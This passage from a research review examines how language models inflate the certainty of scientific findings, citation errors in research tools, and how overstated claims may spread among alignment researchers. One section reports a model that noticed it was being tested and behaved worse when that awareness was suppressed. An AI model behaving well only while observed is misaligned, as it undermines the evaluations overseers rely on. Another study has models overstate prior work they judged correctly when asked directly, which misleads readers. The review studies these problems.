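The measured rate of change depends heavily on how changes are counted. In the news rewrites, the main measure found changes in 44 to 75 percent of sentences, and an older classifier found them in 29 to 42 percent. Counting only clear changes lowers the range to 4 to 16 percent. Increases in certainty outnumbered decreases for all five models by the older classifier, and for four of the five when only clear changes counted. The evidence that models tend to raise certainty is therefore stronger than the evidence about how often they do it. The abstract reports that distortion affects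 "up to 75%" of outputs, while the figures for clear changes are in an appendix.

By the main measure, human journalists changed the certainty of 23.9 percent of the same findings, well below the models' rates. The comparison is rough because the journalists' sentences came from full articles and nobody had asked the journalists to preserve the original certainty.

### Are larger models more careful?

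The five models in the table are mostly small and cheap, so Belem and colleagues also tested larger versions of three of them. For news rewrites, Claude improved from 74.8 percent with Haiku 4.5 to 55.7 percent with Opus 4.7, while Gemini improved only slightly, from 75.3 to 69.5 percent.

The largest and smallest GPT-5.4 models changed similar shares of findings, 46.1 and 44.3 percent. But the largest strengthened only 15.1 percent of findings, so it weakened about 31 percent. Weakening is the opposite of the usual pattern, but it can also mislead readers. Someone who reads that a well-replicated result "may" hold could waste time testing it again. On radiology paraphrases, larger versions were not consistently better.

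### What happens when a model rewrites its own text?

Language models may rewrite a finding several times, for instance when one model summarizes an article that another drafted. To simulate this, Belem and colleagues had each model paraphrase its own output five times and compared every version with the original.

Most of the change in scientific findings happened in the first rewrite, and the rates then stayed about level, but radiology sentences kept becoming more certain over later rewrites. Claude Haiku 4.5 had made about 20 percent of the radiology sentences more certain after one rewrite and 40 percent after five. One sentence about small collections of fluid around the lungs changed from "There could be" to "may be present" and finally to "are present".

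It may be tempting to estimate the effect of a long chain by multiplying the rate for one step, but this doesn't work. If every rewrite had an independent 20 percent chance of strengthening a sentence, the share after five would be

$$1 - 0.8^5 \approx 67\%$$

which is much higher than the measured 40 percent. For the scientific findings, where the rates barely rose after the first step, the calculation would be even further off. A sentence that has already lost its only hedge has little certainty left to gain. Some sentences are also more vulnerable than others, so the first rewrite changes many of the ones that would ever change, and a later rewrite can restore some caution.

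Real chains of citation and summary are even harder to predict because each step has a different writer. The rates for abstracts, citations and machine summaries come from different papers that use different measures. Researchers would have to follow the same claims from experiment to summary to learn how much stronger they become.

### Where the two studies disagree

The two main studies seem to give opposite advice about temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. At zero, the model always picks the most probable word, which is called greedy decoding. Peters and Chin-Yee recommend this setting because the odds of a generalized conclusion were 76 percent lower than at 0.7. But Belem and colleagues found that greedy decoding increased certainty distortion by 9 to 20 percent, mostly by making findings sound more certain.

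Both results could be right, since a finding can become more certain without becoming more general. The studies also used different models and tasks, and Belem and colleagues compared temperatures of 0 and 1, rather than 0 and 0.7. Neither study measured both certainty and generality in the same outputs, so users can't assume that a low temperature protects against both kinds of overstatement.

The advice to use Claude has a similar problem. The Claude models overgeneralized the least in Peters and Chin-Yee's earlier study, but Claude Haiku 4.5 had one of the highest rates of certainty distortion in news rewrites. Haiku 4.5 is smaller and newer than the models in the earlier study, so the comparison doesn't show whether Claude models handle generality well but certainty badly.

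Belem and colleagues added instructions telling the model to preserve the meaning, not to hallucinate (make things up) and to "preserve the degree of certainty in the original text". With all three instructions, distortion fell from 50.6 to 40.1 percent in paraphrases and from 64.3 to 41.9 percent in news rewrites. The first two reduced increases and decreases in certainty by similar proportions. Only the third, the one about certainty, made increases and decreases roughly equal in number.

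An instruction about certainty therefore seems more useful than a general request for accuracy, but the models still changed about 40 percent of the findings. Increases and decreases were equally common, so there is no overall bias across many summaries. Someone who reads only one summary could still get a changed finding.

### Why might models do this?

Shortening is part of the reason language models make a text sound more certain, but it can't be the only one. Hedges are easy to cut because a sentence still makes sense without them, and Belem and colleagues found that shorter rewrites gained certainty more often. But several models also increased the certainty of about half of the news rewrites that were within one word of the original's length.

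The researchers tested two other explanations. Random word choice isn't responsible, since the changes became more common under greedy decoding. To test whether models strengthen claims they already treat as true, the researchers asked the models about each claim separately. The answers had almost no relation to how the claims' certainty changed.

Models may instead have learned the conventions of particular kinds of writing, such as the confident tone of science news. This would fit the higher rates in news rewrites, but the researchers haven't tested it directly.

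Both teams also suspect that the last stages of training, in which developers adjust a model towards answers that people rate highly, contribute to the changes. If raters favor clear and confident answers, the model may learn to leave out hedges. Belem and colleagues cite earlier work in which models answering questions began to favor confident wording after this kind of training. Nobody has shown that it also causes the changes in summaries. A good test would compare rewrites from the same model before and after this training.

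### Do the newest models do better?

Models improved a great deal in 2026, so these results may already be out of date. Grawitch tried the 2025 study's three prompts on ChatGPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and did not consistently see the same generalizations, but he used only one article and presents the result as an anecdote.

*Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (Zyskind, 2026) gives stronger evidence from November 2026, although on a slightly different problem. Zyskind tested whether models would report that earlier work had not answered 40 research questions from newly accepted papers. GPT-6 Astra judged 98 percent of the questions correctly when asked directly, but in ordinary answers it plainly stated that a question was open only 8 percent of the time. All the models made these questions sound partly studied and overstated what related papers had established.

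All six leading systems had such a gap, ranging from 30 to 90 percentage points. Among 22 models given the same papers, the more capable ones judged the questions more accurately but also had larger gaps. The models erred mainly in one direction. When Zyskind supplied papers that did answer a question, the models reported this in 88 to 100 percent of ordinary answers.

The models also identified most of their own overstatements when checking them separately against the full papers, so a lack of understanding isn't the main problem, at least in this task. Zyskind assembled answers in a fixed format from each model's direct judgment and its separate checks of the cited papers. This raised GPT-6 Astra's rate of clear reporting from 8 to 95 percent, a much larger improvement than Belem and colleagues got from instructions alone, though the tasks and models differed.

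These results make it unsafe to assume that overstatement will disappear as models become more capable, though they don't show how often the newest models drop a hedge from a simple summary.

### Do tools that cite their sources do better?

Many people now use research tools that search the web and write an answer with links. Deep research tools do this in many steps and produce a long report. Links should make overstated findings easier to catch, but they introduce other kinds of errors, which people often group together as "hallucinated citations".

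| Error | Example | How to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented reference | The link leads to a paper that never existed | Look for the page and for archived copies |
| Unsupported claim | The paper exists but says nothing about the claim | Compare the claim with the paper |
| Overstated claim | The paper reports a correlation in one small model, and the answer describes a cause in all language models | Compare the strength of the two statements |

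Invented references are the easiest to count. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, checked links from ten models and research tools. Between 5 and 18 percent didn't work. Some had once led to real pages, but 3 to 13 percent had no copy in the Wayback Machine, a large web archive, and had probably never existed.

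The two deep research tools invented 10.7 percent of their links, compared with 4.8 percent for ordinary models with web search. Most of the deep research links came from Google's tool, which invented 13.3 percent of its links. OpenAI's invented only 3.5 percent, so deep research doesn't necessarily lead to more invented links. When Rao and colleagues gave three models a program for checking links, the share of broken links fell below 1 percent. Developers can therefore prevent most broken links, but a working link can still lead to a paper that doesn't support the claim.

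*DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) split each tool's answers into single statements and used a model to check each statement against the sources the tool had listed. In deep research mode, 74.6 percent of You.com's statements and 97.5 percent of Perplexity's had no support in any listed source. The checking model agreed only moderately with human checkers (a correlation of 0.62), so these figures may be quite inaccurate. The 97.5 percent figure also seems hard to reconcile with the paper's finding that 40 to 80 percent of each system's citations were accurate.

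*DeepTRACE* also measures overconfidence, but only on debate questions. An answer counts as overconfident if it gives one side of the debate in a very confident tone. Deep research modes did better on this measure than ordinary search modes. However, the measure doesn't compare the answer's tone with that of its sources, so it can't show whether a tool strengthened the sources' claims.

A later audit, *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026), explains more about how the errors arise. It examined three open-source tools that each divide the work among several models. Some models search and take notes, and a main one, the orchestrator, assembles the report. Among sentences that needed a citation, the share supported by their cited sources (citation recall) was 58.7 percent for Nvidia's AI-Q, 28.5 percent for MS-Agent and 7.1 percent for TrajectoryKit.

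A tool can score low for reasons other than inventing content. Invented content accounted for about 31 percent of the errors traced in AI-Q's reports, 11 percent in MS-Agent's and 95 percent in TrajectoryKit's. If the traced errors are typical, roughly 13 percent of AI-Q's sentences and 8 percent of MS-Agent's contained invented content, so MS-Agent probably invented less even though its citation recall was half of AI-Q's. Many of MS-Agent's other errors were missing or wrong citations, and it sometimes cited its own internal notes instead of a source.

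Hirsch and colleagues also found that summaries of single documents were usually reliable. In AI-Q and MS-Agent, the steps that handled one document at a time made errors in 0.9 to 6.4 percent of cases. When AI-Q summarized all the documents from a search together, 62 percent of the sentences had errors, including faulty citations. Replacing the notes given to AI-Q's orchestrator with short extracts from the original pages raised citation recall by about five percentage points. Someone who wants to know what one paper found may therefore get a more reliable answer by giving a tool that paper than by asking for a report on the whole topic.

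None of these three audits reports how often a tool overstated a source that was real and relevant. Hirsch and colleagues come closest, because they count a sentence as a hallucination if its source material only partly supports it. But this puts changing "is associated with" to "drives" in the same category as making up a statistic. A tool could score well on links and relevance and still turn tentative findings into firm ones.

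### Would the same happen with interpretability papers?

None of the studies in this section reports separate results for interpretability papers. Peters and Chin-Yee used mostly medical texts, and the 500 abstracts in the certainty study came from psychology, medicine, biology and environmental science. The 397 single-sentence findings included some from computer science, but the researchers don't give a separate rate for those.

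The results on certainty probably apply to interpretability better than the results on generality do. Interpretability researchers hedge with the same words as other scientists, and models strengthened hedged sentences most often. The generality test relied heavily on changes in tense, but the more important change in interpretability would be from "GPT-2 small" to "language models".

Neither test was designed to detect a change in the kind of causal claim. If a model replaced "sentiment is decodable from layer 12" with "layer 12 computes sentiment", the finding would move up two rungs of the causal ladder. Both tests could easily miss this change, because both sentences are in the present tense and neither contains a hedge.

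## What does this do to the shared beliefs of alignment researchers?

Overstated wording matters most if it changes what researchers believe and what they work on. Nobody seems to have measured whether it has this effect on alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems behave as people intend. The available evidence comes from mathematical models, experiments on other readers, and public statements by a few well-known researchers.

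### How wording and repetition can change a belief

Suppose a researcher thinks a claim about a model is as likely to be true as false, so her odds are 1 to 1. She then reads a hedged result that is three times as likely to occur if the claim is true as if it is false. That factor of three is the likelihood ratio, and Bayes' rule tells her to multiply her odds by it:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{result} \mid \text{claim true})}{P(\text{result} \mid \text{claim false})}$$

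Her odds become 3 to 1, or a probability of 75 percent. If she had read a summary without the hedge, she might have given the same result a ratio of 10, which would have made her odds 10 to 1, or 91 percent.

Repetition can have a larger effect. Suppose she reads the result correctly and then finds four reviews that repeat it without adding data. Her confidence should stay at 75 percent. If she counts each review as independent evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2, her odds become 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 48 to 1, or 98 percent, even if all four reviews quote the result perfectly.

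These mistakes also affect how she responds to later evidence. The last column shows her belief after she sees a new experiment that counts against the claim as strongly as the first one counted for it (a ratio of 1/3).

| How she reads the literature | Belief at first | After the contrary result |
|---|---|---|
| She reads the hedged result correctly | 75% | 50% |
| She takes the result to be stronger than it is | 91% | 77% |
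| She counts four reviews as new evidence | 98% | 94% |

The two experiments cancel out, so the researcher should be back at even odds. If she has also counted the reviews as evidence, she will hardly change her mind and may see little reason to look into the disagreement.

The numbers in this example are invented, and real reviews can add evidence. A reviewer who has rerun the code, or who knows of several failed attempts, adds information by endorsing or doubting a result. The example applies only to the extent that readers mistake repetition for evidence.

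### Do readers make these mistakes?

*Any consensus will do* (Yousif, Aboody and Keil, 2018) tested this on 240 American adults, using invented news articles about Japan's economy. Two groups read four articles that predicted growth and one that didn't. For one group, the four optimistic articles each cited a different expert, and for the other they all cited the same one. A third group read one article on each side.

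On a 100-point scale, people who read about four experts were 15 points more confident in growth than the third group, and people who read about one expert four times were 13 points more confident. Most could identify the experts afterwards, so they hadn't overlooked the names.

Some participants may have assumed that each journalist had checked the expert's claim, so the researchers repeated the experiment with student essays about a tax proposal. Students were unlikely to have checked anything. Confidence rose by about 8 points whether the essays cited four sources or one. The later journal version, *The Illusion of Consensus*, reports four experiments with the same conclusion.

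The researchers describe people as equally confident in both cases, which slightly overstates the result. With 80 people in each group, the two-point gap in the first experiment is compatible with a true difference of about −4 to 8 points. Participants may have discounted the repeated expert somewhat, but clearly not enough to treat four articles as one.

Specialists might do better. In Enke and Zimmermann (2019), *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, many people double-counted related reports, but how much they did so varied substantially between individuals and depended heavily on the complexity of the problem. An interpretability researcher will probably notice when two papers rely on the same experiment, but is less likely to notice when the citations linking them to it pass through a dozen surveys, as they did in the β-amyloid literature that Greenberg mapped.

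There is also some evidence that confident wording affects beliefs. In the trial by Boutron and colleagues, spin raised clinicians' ratings of a treatment's benefit only slightly. Belem and colleagues cite work by Wu and colleagues and by Guingrich and colleagues in which people changed their beliefs more when a language model sounded more confident. But the clinicians, who had research training, are the better comparison for alignment researchers.

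In *LLM or Human?*, Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026) studied readers even closer to alignment researchers. They showed 69 people with some background in machine learning abstracts of machine-learning papers in three versions: the original, one edited by a language model, and one written by the model from the full paper. Participants who weren't told which was which identified the version correctly in 35 of 98 cases, about the rate expected from guessing. They recognized only three of the 33 fully machine-written abstracts.

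When participants saw all three versions together, they preferred the machine-edited one 45 percent of the time and each of the others 27 to 28 percent of the time. This preference came mostly from people who knew how each version had been written, and the rest had no significant preference. So the experiment doesn't show that machine editing itself makes a text more persuasive.

Akpinar and colleagues also didn't check whether the model had removed hedges, or ask whether readers believed particular findings. But their result suggests that researchers can't count on recognizing a machine-written summary by its style and then reading it more carefully.

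### When a group stops learning

Individual mistakes don't always lead to a shared one, since people may err in different directions. The theory of information cascades explains how a whole group can make the same mistake even if every member reasons perfectly. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch developed it in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (1992) to explain fads and other sudden shifts in behavior.

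Suppose researchers decide, one after another, whether to adopt a new interpretability method that has an even chance of being useful. Each runs a private test that is right 70 percent of the time. Each also sees the earlier researchers' decisions, but not their test results.

1. The first researcher follows her own test.
2. The second can infer her result from her decision. If his own test agrees, he does the same as she did. If it disagrees, the evidence is balanced and he tosses a coin.
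3. Suppose both adopt the method. The third researcher should now adopt it even if her own test came out badly, because the first test was certainly favorable and the second probably was.
4. The fourth learns nothing from the third's decision, since she would have adopted the method either way. He is in the same position as she was, and so is everyone after him.

With these numbers, there is a 79 percent chance that a cascade has started after only two decisions. If each test is right with probability $p$, the chance that the group ends up in the correct cascade is

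$$\frac{p(p+1)}{2(1-p+p^2)}$$

For $p = 0.7$, this is about 75 percent, however many people join the queue. A thousand researchers would be only slightly more reliable than one researcher with one test. If eleven of them instead shared their test results and followed the majority, they would be right about 92 percent of the time.

A cascade can also collapse easily. Thousands of people may be relying on two or three test results, so one good public experiment can be enough to reverse it.

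*Beliefs and Social Networks* (Zollman, 2025), a review of research on how groups form beliefs, reports that laboratory experiments largely confirm the theory's predictions for groups, but that individuals are less predictable. Some follow their own evidence when, according to the theory, they should copy others, so later participants can learn from their choices. But participants fail to realize that the later decisions in a cascade add almost no information, which makes the problem worse.

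The theory of information cascades depends on people seeing each other's decisions but not the evidence behind them. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) contrasts this with a group whose members can see all the earlier test results and eventually settle on the right answer.

Alignment researchers are usually closer to this second group, because they publish their data and often their code. A cascade about a published finding shouldn't last long if people read the experiments. But a half-sentence citation is much like a decision in the model, because it shows that an author accepts a claim but not why. A researcher who relies on such citations misses evidence she could have read. She also can't see the failed replications that other teams never wrote up.

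The cascade model describes how researchers choose topics better than it describes how they come to believe a particular result. Outsiders can see that a respected team has taken up or dropped a method, but they may know little about the team's reasons. Google DeepMind's decision to give sparse autoencoders lower priority could therefore start a cascade of its own, even though the team published its results. Researchers who copy the decision without reading about the task and the comparison behind it will overestimate how much they have learned from it.

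### Can researchers be too well connected?

In a small field, news of a result reaches everyone quickly. Zollman argues in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* that this can be harmful. In his example, four doctors put the chance that a new treatment is better than the old one at 33, 49, 51 and 66 percent. The two who favor the new treatment test it, and the other two keep using the old one.

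The new treatment is better, but both tests happen to come out slightly against it, each with a likelihood ratio of 2/3. When the doctors share the results, their estimates fall to 18, 30, 32 and 46 percent. None of them now favors the new treatment, so nobody tests it again and the mistake is permanent. If the most optimistic doctor had known only about her own test, her estimate would still have been 56 percent and she would have tried the treatment again.

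Zollman then simulated larger groups with different connections. Groups whose members saw only their two neighbors' results found the better treatment more often than groups whose members saw everyone's results, but they took much longer. Sparse connections help because a run of bad luck doesn't discourage everyone at once.

In Zollman's model, a group can wrongly abandon a good new method, but it can't wrongly settle on a bad one, because continued testing will eventually show that it is bad. The model therefore does little to explain why people believed overstated claims about induction heads. It is more relevant to negative findings repeated without their caveats, such as a claim that sparse autoencoders have failed.

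The advantage of sparse connections is also limited to hard problems. Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner (2016), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, point out that Zollman's simulations compared success rates of 50 and 50.1 percent. With six researchers each running 1,000 trials per round, the advantage fell to about two percentage points when the better option succeeded 51 percent of the time, and to effectively zero at 53 percent. The advantage was larger with fewer trials per round. Rosenstock and colleagues call cutting connections "a robustly poor recommendation".

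Alignment research meets some of Zollman's assumptions. Many interpretability topics have only a few active teams, and a team that drops a method stops producing evidence about it. But researchers also choose methods for reasons other than believing they are the best, such as curiosity or existing funding, which keeps some variety in the field. Nobody knows whether competing methods differ as little as they do in the simulations. The simulated researchers also exchange exact results, so the model leaves out the effect of wording.

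Unequal influence may be a more realistic concern than fast communication. In another kind of model that Zollman reviews, people repeatedly average their opinions with those of their contacts. They count the same opinions several times, and the best-connected people have the most influence on the result. In two experiments, groups' estimates did move towards the initial guesses of people with more connections. This helps if those people are the best informed. In interpretability, researchers at a few large companies have a wider audience than most and better access to large models, so their influence may be partly deserved.

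### How a false claim can become accepted

*Publication bias and the canonization of false facts* (Nissen, Magidson and colleagues, 2016) models the opposite mistake, in which a community accepts a false claim. In the model, researchers test a claim repeatedly, and readers update their beliefs after each published result. Testing stops once belief in the claim rises above an upper limit, such as 99.9 percent, or falls below a lower one.

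The trouble starts because researchers publish every positive result but only some of the negative ones, and readers don't allow for this. Let $\alpha$ be the chance that a test of a false claim comes out positive, and $\rho_0$ the chance that a negative result gets published. The share of positive results among published tests of a false claim is then

$$\omega_F = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha + (1-\alpha)\rho_0}$$

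Suppose a claim is false, $\alpha$ is 5 percent, and researchers publish every positive result but only one negative result in ten. About 34 percent of the published tests will be positive, compared with 5 percent of all tests. If tests also miss a true effect 40 percent of the time, a reader who knows these error rates will multiply her odds that the claim is true by 12 after a positive paper and divide them by about 2.4 after a negative one. On average, each new paper will make the false claim look more likely to her.

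Nissen and colleagues found that, with these error rates and strict limits, a community would probably accept a false claim unless negative results were at least 20 percent as likely as positive ones to be published. Below roughly that level, demanding more evidence doesn't help, because the extra evidence is biased too.

Real publication rates for negative results can be that low. The researchers cite a review of antidepressant trials in which 37 of 38 positive trials were published as positive, but only three of 24 negative trials were published as negative. Another five negative trials were spun as positive in print, which added to the imbalance.

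In one variation of their model, Nissen and colleagues set the real false-positive rate at 25 percent while readers still believed it was 5 percent. Readers then gave each positive result more weight than it deserved. The model didn't include the wording of results, but readers would make a similar mistake if a summary dropped a result's hedges. Under those conditions, a community could accept some false claims even if researchers published every negative result.

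In a more hopeful variation, negative results became easier to publish as a claim grew more popular, because the failure of a popular claim is more surprising. This greatly reduced how many false claims became accepted. Something similar seems to happen in interpretability. Hase and colleagues questioned causal tracing after it had become well known, and Yin and Steinhardt did the same for induction heads.

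Nobody has counted the negative results that interpretability researchers leave unpublished, so it is unclear whether the field is above or below the 20 percent threshold. Teams have forums to post on, but they may prefer starting a new project to writing up a failed one.

The model also assumes that a claim is either true or false and that every experiment tests the same claim. Interpretability claims are often right in a narrow form and wrong in a broad one, as happened with induction heads. Researchers could publish every relevant result and still come to believe the broad claim if they treat evidence for the narrow claim as evidence for the broad one.

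### What alignment researchers say in public

Well-known researchers don't appear to share one inflated view of interpretability. In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company aimed to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027. He expected interpretability to become a dependable way to diagnose even very advanced AI within five to ten years.

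A month later Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, published *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*. He argued that no current line of research, including interpretability, was likely to provide highly reliable safety checks for superintelligent systems. He still thought interpretability was worth pursuing as one safeguard among several. Hendrycks and Hiscott's more critical article appeared the same month.

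In December 2025 Nanda's team announced a more pragmatic approach. They would concentrate on specific safety problems where they could measure progress, instead of aiming to reverse-engineer models completely. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, responded by defending the more ambitious goal.

These positions contradict each other less than the titles suggest. Amodei was describing a goal and a bet about the future, and "most problems" allows for exceptions such as the deceptive systems that worried Nanda. The two men also had different standards of reliability in mind. A reader who knew only the titles could easily conclude that one thought interpretability would solve the problem and the other thought it was useless.

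The debate is evidence against a field-wide cascade, because people with access to much of the same research reached different conclusions and explained their reasons. But it is mostly about what interpretability might achieve, and someone can be pessimistic about that and still believe an overstated version of a particular finding. A few prominent writers also aren't a representative sample of the field. Newcomers and researchers in other areas of alignment probably depend more on summaries, and they are less likely to write essays about their views.

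A survey could fill this gap, but none seems to have asked alignment researchers how confident they are in specific interpretability findings and where they learned about them. Asking whether interpretability is promising wouldn't be enough, because a researcher might say yes because of an overstated claim, or because she has read the experiments closely and sees how to improve them.

### When a safety judgment relies on interpretability

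Beliefs about interpretability have practical consequences when a company uses interpretability to help decide whether a model is safe. Anthropic did this in September 2025 in its system card (a developer's published report on a model's abilities and risks) for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model sometimes said that it seemed to be in a test, so it may have been behaving well only for that reason.

Anthropic's researchers suppressed internal representations connected with the model recognizing a test, and in some cases it then behaved worse. The system card reported this, but the company still judged the model to be its most aligned so far, based on this result and many other tests.

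In this example, the safety report included an unwelcome result from the experiment, which is perhaps unsurprising, since the same company produced both. The risk of distortion is greater at the next step, when someone might summarize the work as "Anthropic switched off the model's awareness of tests and it still behaved well." This leaves out the cases where behavior got worse. It also implies that the researchers had found every representation the model could use to recognize a test, which suppressing some of them can't establish.

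One system card can't show how carefully companies usually report such evidence. To find out, someone would need to compare many safety reports with the experiments behind them, including reports written by people who did not do the interpretability work.

### Why the effect may be small

Alignment researchers probably resist overstated claims better than the participants in these experiments. The field is small enough that a researcher who doubts a result can often ask the people who produced it. Many of the models and much of the code are public, so she can also test the result herself. Critics respond quickly on forums. DeepMind's change of direction shows that a prominent team can revise its views in public.

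People who work on a topic tend to know its caveats, as the papers that tested the induction-head claim suggest. If most of the people who decide how to use interpretability are specialists, careless wording elsewhere may not matter much.

But public criticism doesn't always reach the people who hold the mistaken belief. In one model Zollman describes, only people who have already heard a false claim pass on its correction, so the correction spreads less widely than the error. Letrud and Hernes (2019), in *Affirmative citation bias in scientific myth debunking*, found that criticism can even lend support to the claim it attacks. They examined 613 articles that cited three publications exposing scientific myths. Of these, 468 affirmed the myth, 105 were neutral, and only 40 rejected it.

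Those three myths had circulated for years. Interpretability claims are much newer, so corrections may be more likely to succeed, but the early signs are mixed. In 2026, the year after Yin and Steinhardt's correction, Kapl and colleagues described induction heads cautiously, but the survey *Not All Attention Is Equal* still repeated the strong claim.

So overstated wording could plausibly shift alignment researchers' beliefs, but the size of the effect is unknown and may be close to zero for specialists. One way to test this directly is to show researchers either the original version of a finding or a typical restatement, then ask how likely the claim is to be true. If their answers varied as much as those in the experiment on Japan's economy, about 130 people per version would be needed for a good chance of detecting a seven-point difference. Recruiting that many would be hard in such a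 small field, but fewer would be needed if each person rated several findings.

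## What helps a claim keep its original strength?

Authors, reviewers, toolmakers and readers can help stop a claim from growing stronger as people repeat it. Most of the remedies below are only proposals. Researchers have tested reporting checklists and an editorial intervention in medicine, with disappointing results. They have also tested instructions that tell language models to preserve a claim's level of certainty, which helped somewhat.

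### What authors can disclose

Lin and Liu want authors to disclose what their causal claims depend on. They borrow the idea from econometrics, where researchers who claim an effect are expected to explain early on why their data can identify it. Their protocol asks authors to do five things:

1. Say in the abstract whether the paper claims a cause or only an association.
2. If it claims a cause, name the identification strategy, meaning the method that is supposed to single out that cause.
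3. List the assumptions in a numbered section, with reasons and evidence for each.
4. For each core assumption, run a test that could refute it, show how the results would change if it were false, or name a finding that would count against it.
5. Discuss how the conclusions would change if the key assumptions failed.

Naming a finding that would count against an assumption takes only a sentence, so authors can follow the protocol without running new experiments.

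Joshi and colleagues offer a checklist of seven items, which is more concerned with wording. Suppose a researcher copies the activations of five attention heads in GPT-2 small between positive and negative film reviews, and the model's verdicts change. She writes, "We have found the circuit that computes sentiment in language models." Her checklist might look like this:

| Item | Her answer |
|---|---|
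| What did I measure? | The change in the model's preference for "positive" over "negative" |
| Which rung is my method on? | Intervention |
| Which rung does my claim need? | Counterfactual, because of "the circuit" and "computes" |
| Is the method's rung high enough? | No, so I need more experiments or a weaker sentence |
| Which alternatives remain? | Other heads may do the same job, or the patch may open an unused route |
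| What did I vary to test robustness? | The wording of the prompts, but not the type of patch |
| Where does the result apply? | GPT-2 small and short English film reviews |

The abstract could meet both sets of requirements by saying, "In GPT-2 small, replacing the activations of five attention heads changes how the model classifies short English film reviews. This causal claim is based on activation patching and assumes that the patches do not activate pathways the model normally leaves unused."

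In the main text, she would explain how she could test the assumption. For example, she could check whether the patched activations resemble those from ordinary reviews, since unusual activations seem more likely to activate a pathway the model doesn't normally use. If the assumption failed, she could still report that the patch changes the verdicts, but not that the five heads produce them in normal use.

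An author could pass the checklist's rung check by giving the same experiment a higher-ranked name. Joshi and colleagues place activation patching on the middle rung and "interchange interventions" on the top one, although both can consist of copying activations from one run into another.

They also describe two papers whose wording fits their methods well. One reports that sparse autoencoders "struggle to reach baseline", and the other that "probes may be promising". Both phrases describe only how a method performed. Other authors could write this way without making their sentences longer, though it suits evaluations better than papers that aim to explain a mechanism.

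Neither team has tested whether its list changes what authors write or what readers believe. Lin and Liu use economics as a precedent, but they acknowledge that economists still argue about identification, and they offer no evidence that disclosure made economists' claims more accurate.

### Did reporting guidelines reduce spin in medicine?

Medical researchers have had a similar checklist since 2008. CONSORT for Abstracts lists what the abstract of a randomized trial should contain, such as the number of patients and the size and precision of the main effect.

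Tonkic, Rudan and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Quality of Reporting in Randomized Controlled Trial Abstracts*, scored 606 abstracts on diabetic foot disease against its 17 items. The median score rose from 35 percent before 2008 to 41 percent afterwards, which is about one extra item. But scores had already been rising before the guideline, so the researchers fitted a model that separates the existing trend from any change in 2008:

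$$\text{score} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 t + \beta_2 D + \beta_3 D t$$

Here $t$ is the number of years since 2008 (negative for earlier years), and $D$ is 0 before 2008 and 1 from then on. The existing trend, $\beta_1$, was 0.63 percentage points a year. The guideline should have produced a jump ($\beta_2$) or a steeper rise ($\beta_3$). The estimates were −2.5 points for the jump and −0.29 points a year for the change in slope, and neither differed significantly from zero.

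Tonkic and colleagues are a little too firm when they conclude in their abstract that the improvement "is not attributable to the guideline itself". The 95 percent confidence interval for the change in slope reaches 0.24 points a year, which would total about four points by 2026. A small benefit is still possible, though the data show no sign of one.

Abstracts of psychiatry trials improved too, from an average score of 38.4 percent to 45.4 percent, according to *Assessing reporting quality of randomized controlled trial abstracts in psychiatry*. After the guideline, abstracts scored 45.9 percent in journals that endorsed it and 45.4 percent in journals that didn't, so endorsement alone seems to have made little difference.

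A more complete abstract can still contain spin. In Tonkic and colleagues' sample, 293 abstracts (48 percent) claimed a benefit that readers couldn't verify from the numbers in the abstract. The researchers didn't consult the full papers, so they don't know how many of these claims were unjustified. Seventeen years after the guideline appeared, *Spin in the Titles and Abstracts* (Hamdan, Niewchas and colleagues, 2025) reported spin in 35 of 66 abstracts of allergy and immunology trials with nonsignificant main results.

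Some authors also say they have followed a guideline when they haven't. *Spin and reporting quality in systematic reviews of nonrandomized studies* describes 19 dental reviews whose authors said they followed PRISMA, a guideline for such reviews, but left out the funding information it requires. Lin and Liu anticipate this problem and want reviewers to distinguish real assumptions and tests from boilerplate. The dental study also found more spin in abstracts without fixed headings, although journals that require headings may differ in other ways.

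The most direct test was a 2021 randomized trial by Ghannad, Yang and colleagues, which found that an editorial intervention meant to reduce spin in the conclusions of abstracts had no significant effect. A medical bulletin covered the trial under the title *An unsuccessful initiative to reduce ‘spin’ in biomedical literature*. One trial doesn't rule out a small benefit, but it is a reason to doubt that editors can solve the problem just by asking.

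Authors may start reporting simple factual items more readily than others. After 2008, the share of diabetic foot abstracts that gave a trial registration rose from 3.5 to 23.4 percent, while the share that properly described how patients were randomized barely changed (3.5 to 3.7 percent). If interpretability follows the same pattern, authors will start naming the model they tested long before they discuss what happens if their assumptions fail.

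### What do reviewers check?

Peer reviewers can ask authors to tone down a claim, but they often don't notice when one is overstated. *The presence of spin in systematic reviews focused on diabetic neuropathy* cites a study in which reviewers missed spin in nearly 80 percent of the papers, and 15 percent of reviewers asked authors to add spin.

Reviewers also have little guidance on checking citations. *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication* (Fang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examined the 2026 reviewer guidelines of six major conferences on AI and human-computer interaction. None explained how to judge whether a source supports the sentence that cites it. Only ICLR explicitly encouraged reviewers to look up related work and citations.

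The researchers then interviewed 12 reviewers, who said they focused on checking citations that supported a paper's main comparisons or its claim to fill a gap. They tended to skip citations in the background section, especially if the text sounded reasonable or matched what they already knew. One said that without good knowledge of a field, "90% of the citations can't be verified".

Reviewers can easily miss overstatements of well-known interpretability claims. Authors are likely to mention induction heads or stored facts in the background section, which reviewers read least carefully, and a popular overstatement will sound familiar. Conferences could ask each reviewer to check just two or three background citations against their sources.

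Fang and colleagues also surveyed 203 researchers with reviewing experience, but only 3 to 4 percent of those they emailed completed the survey. Respondents may care more about citations than most reviewers do, so ordinary reviewers could be checking citations even less than respondents are.

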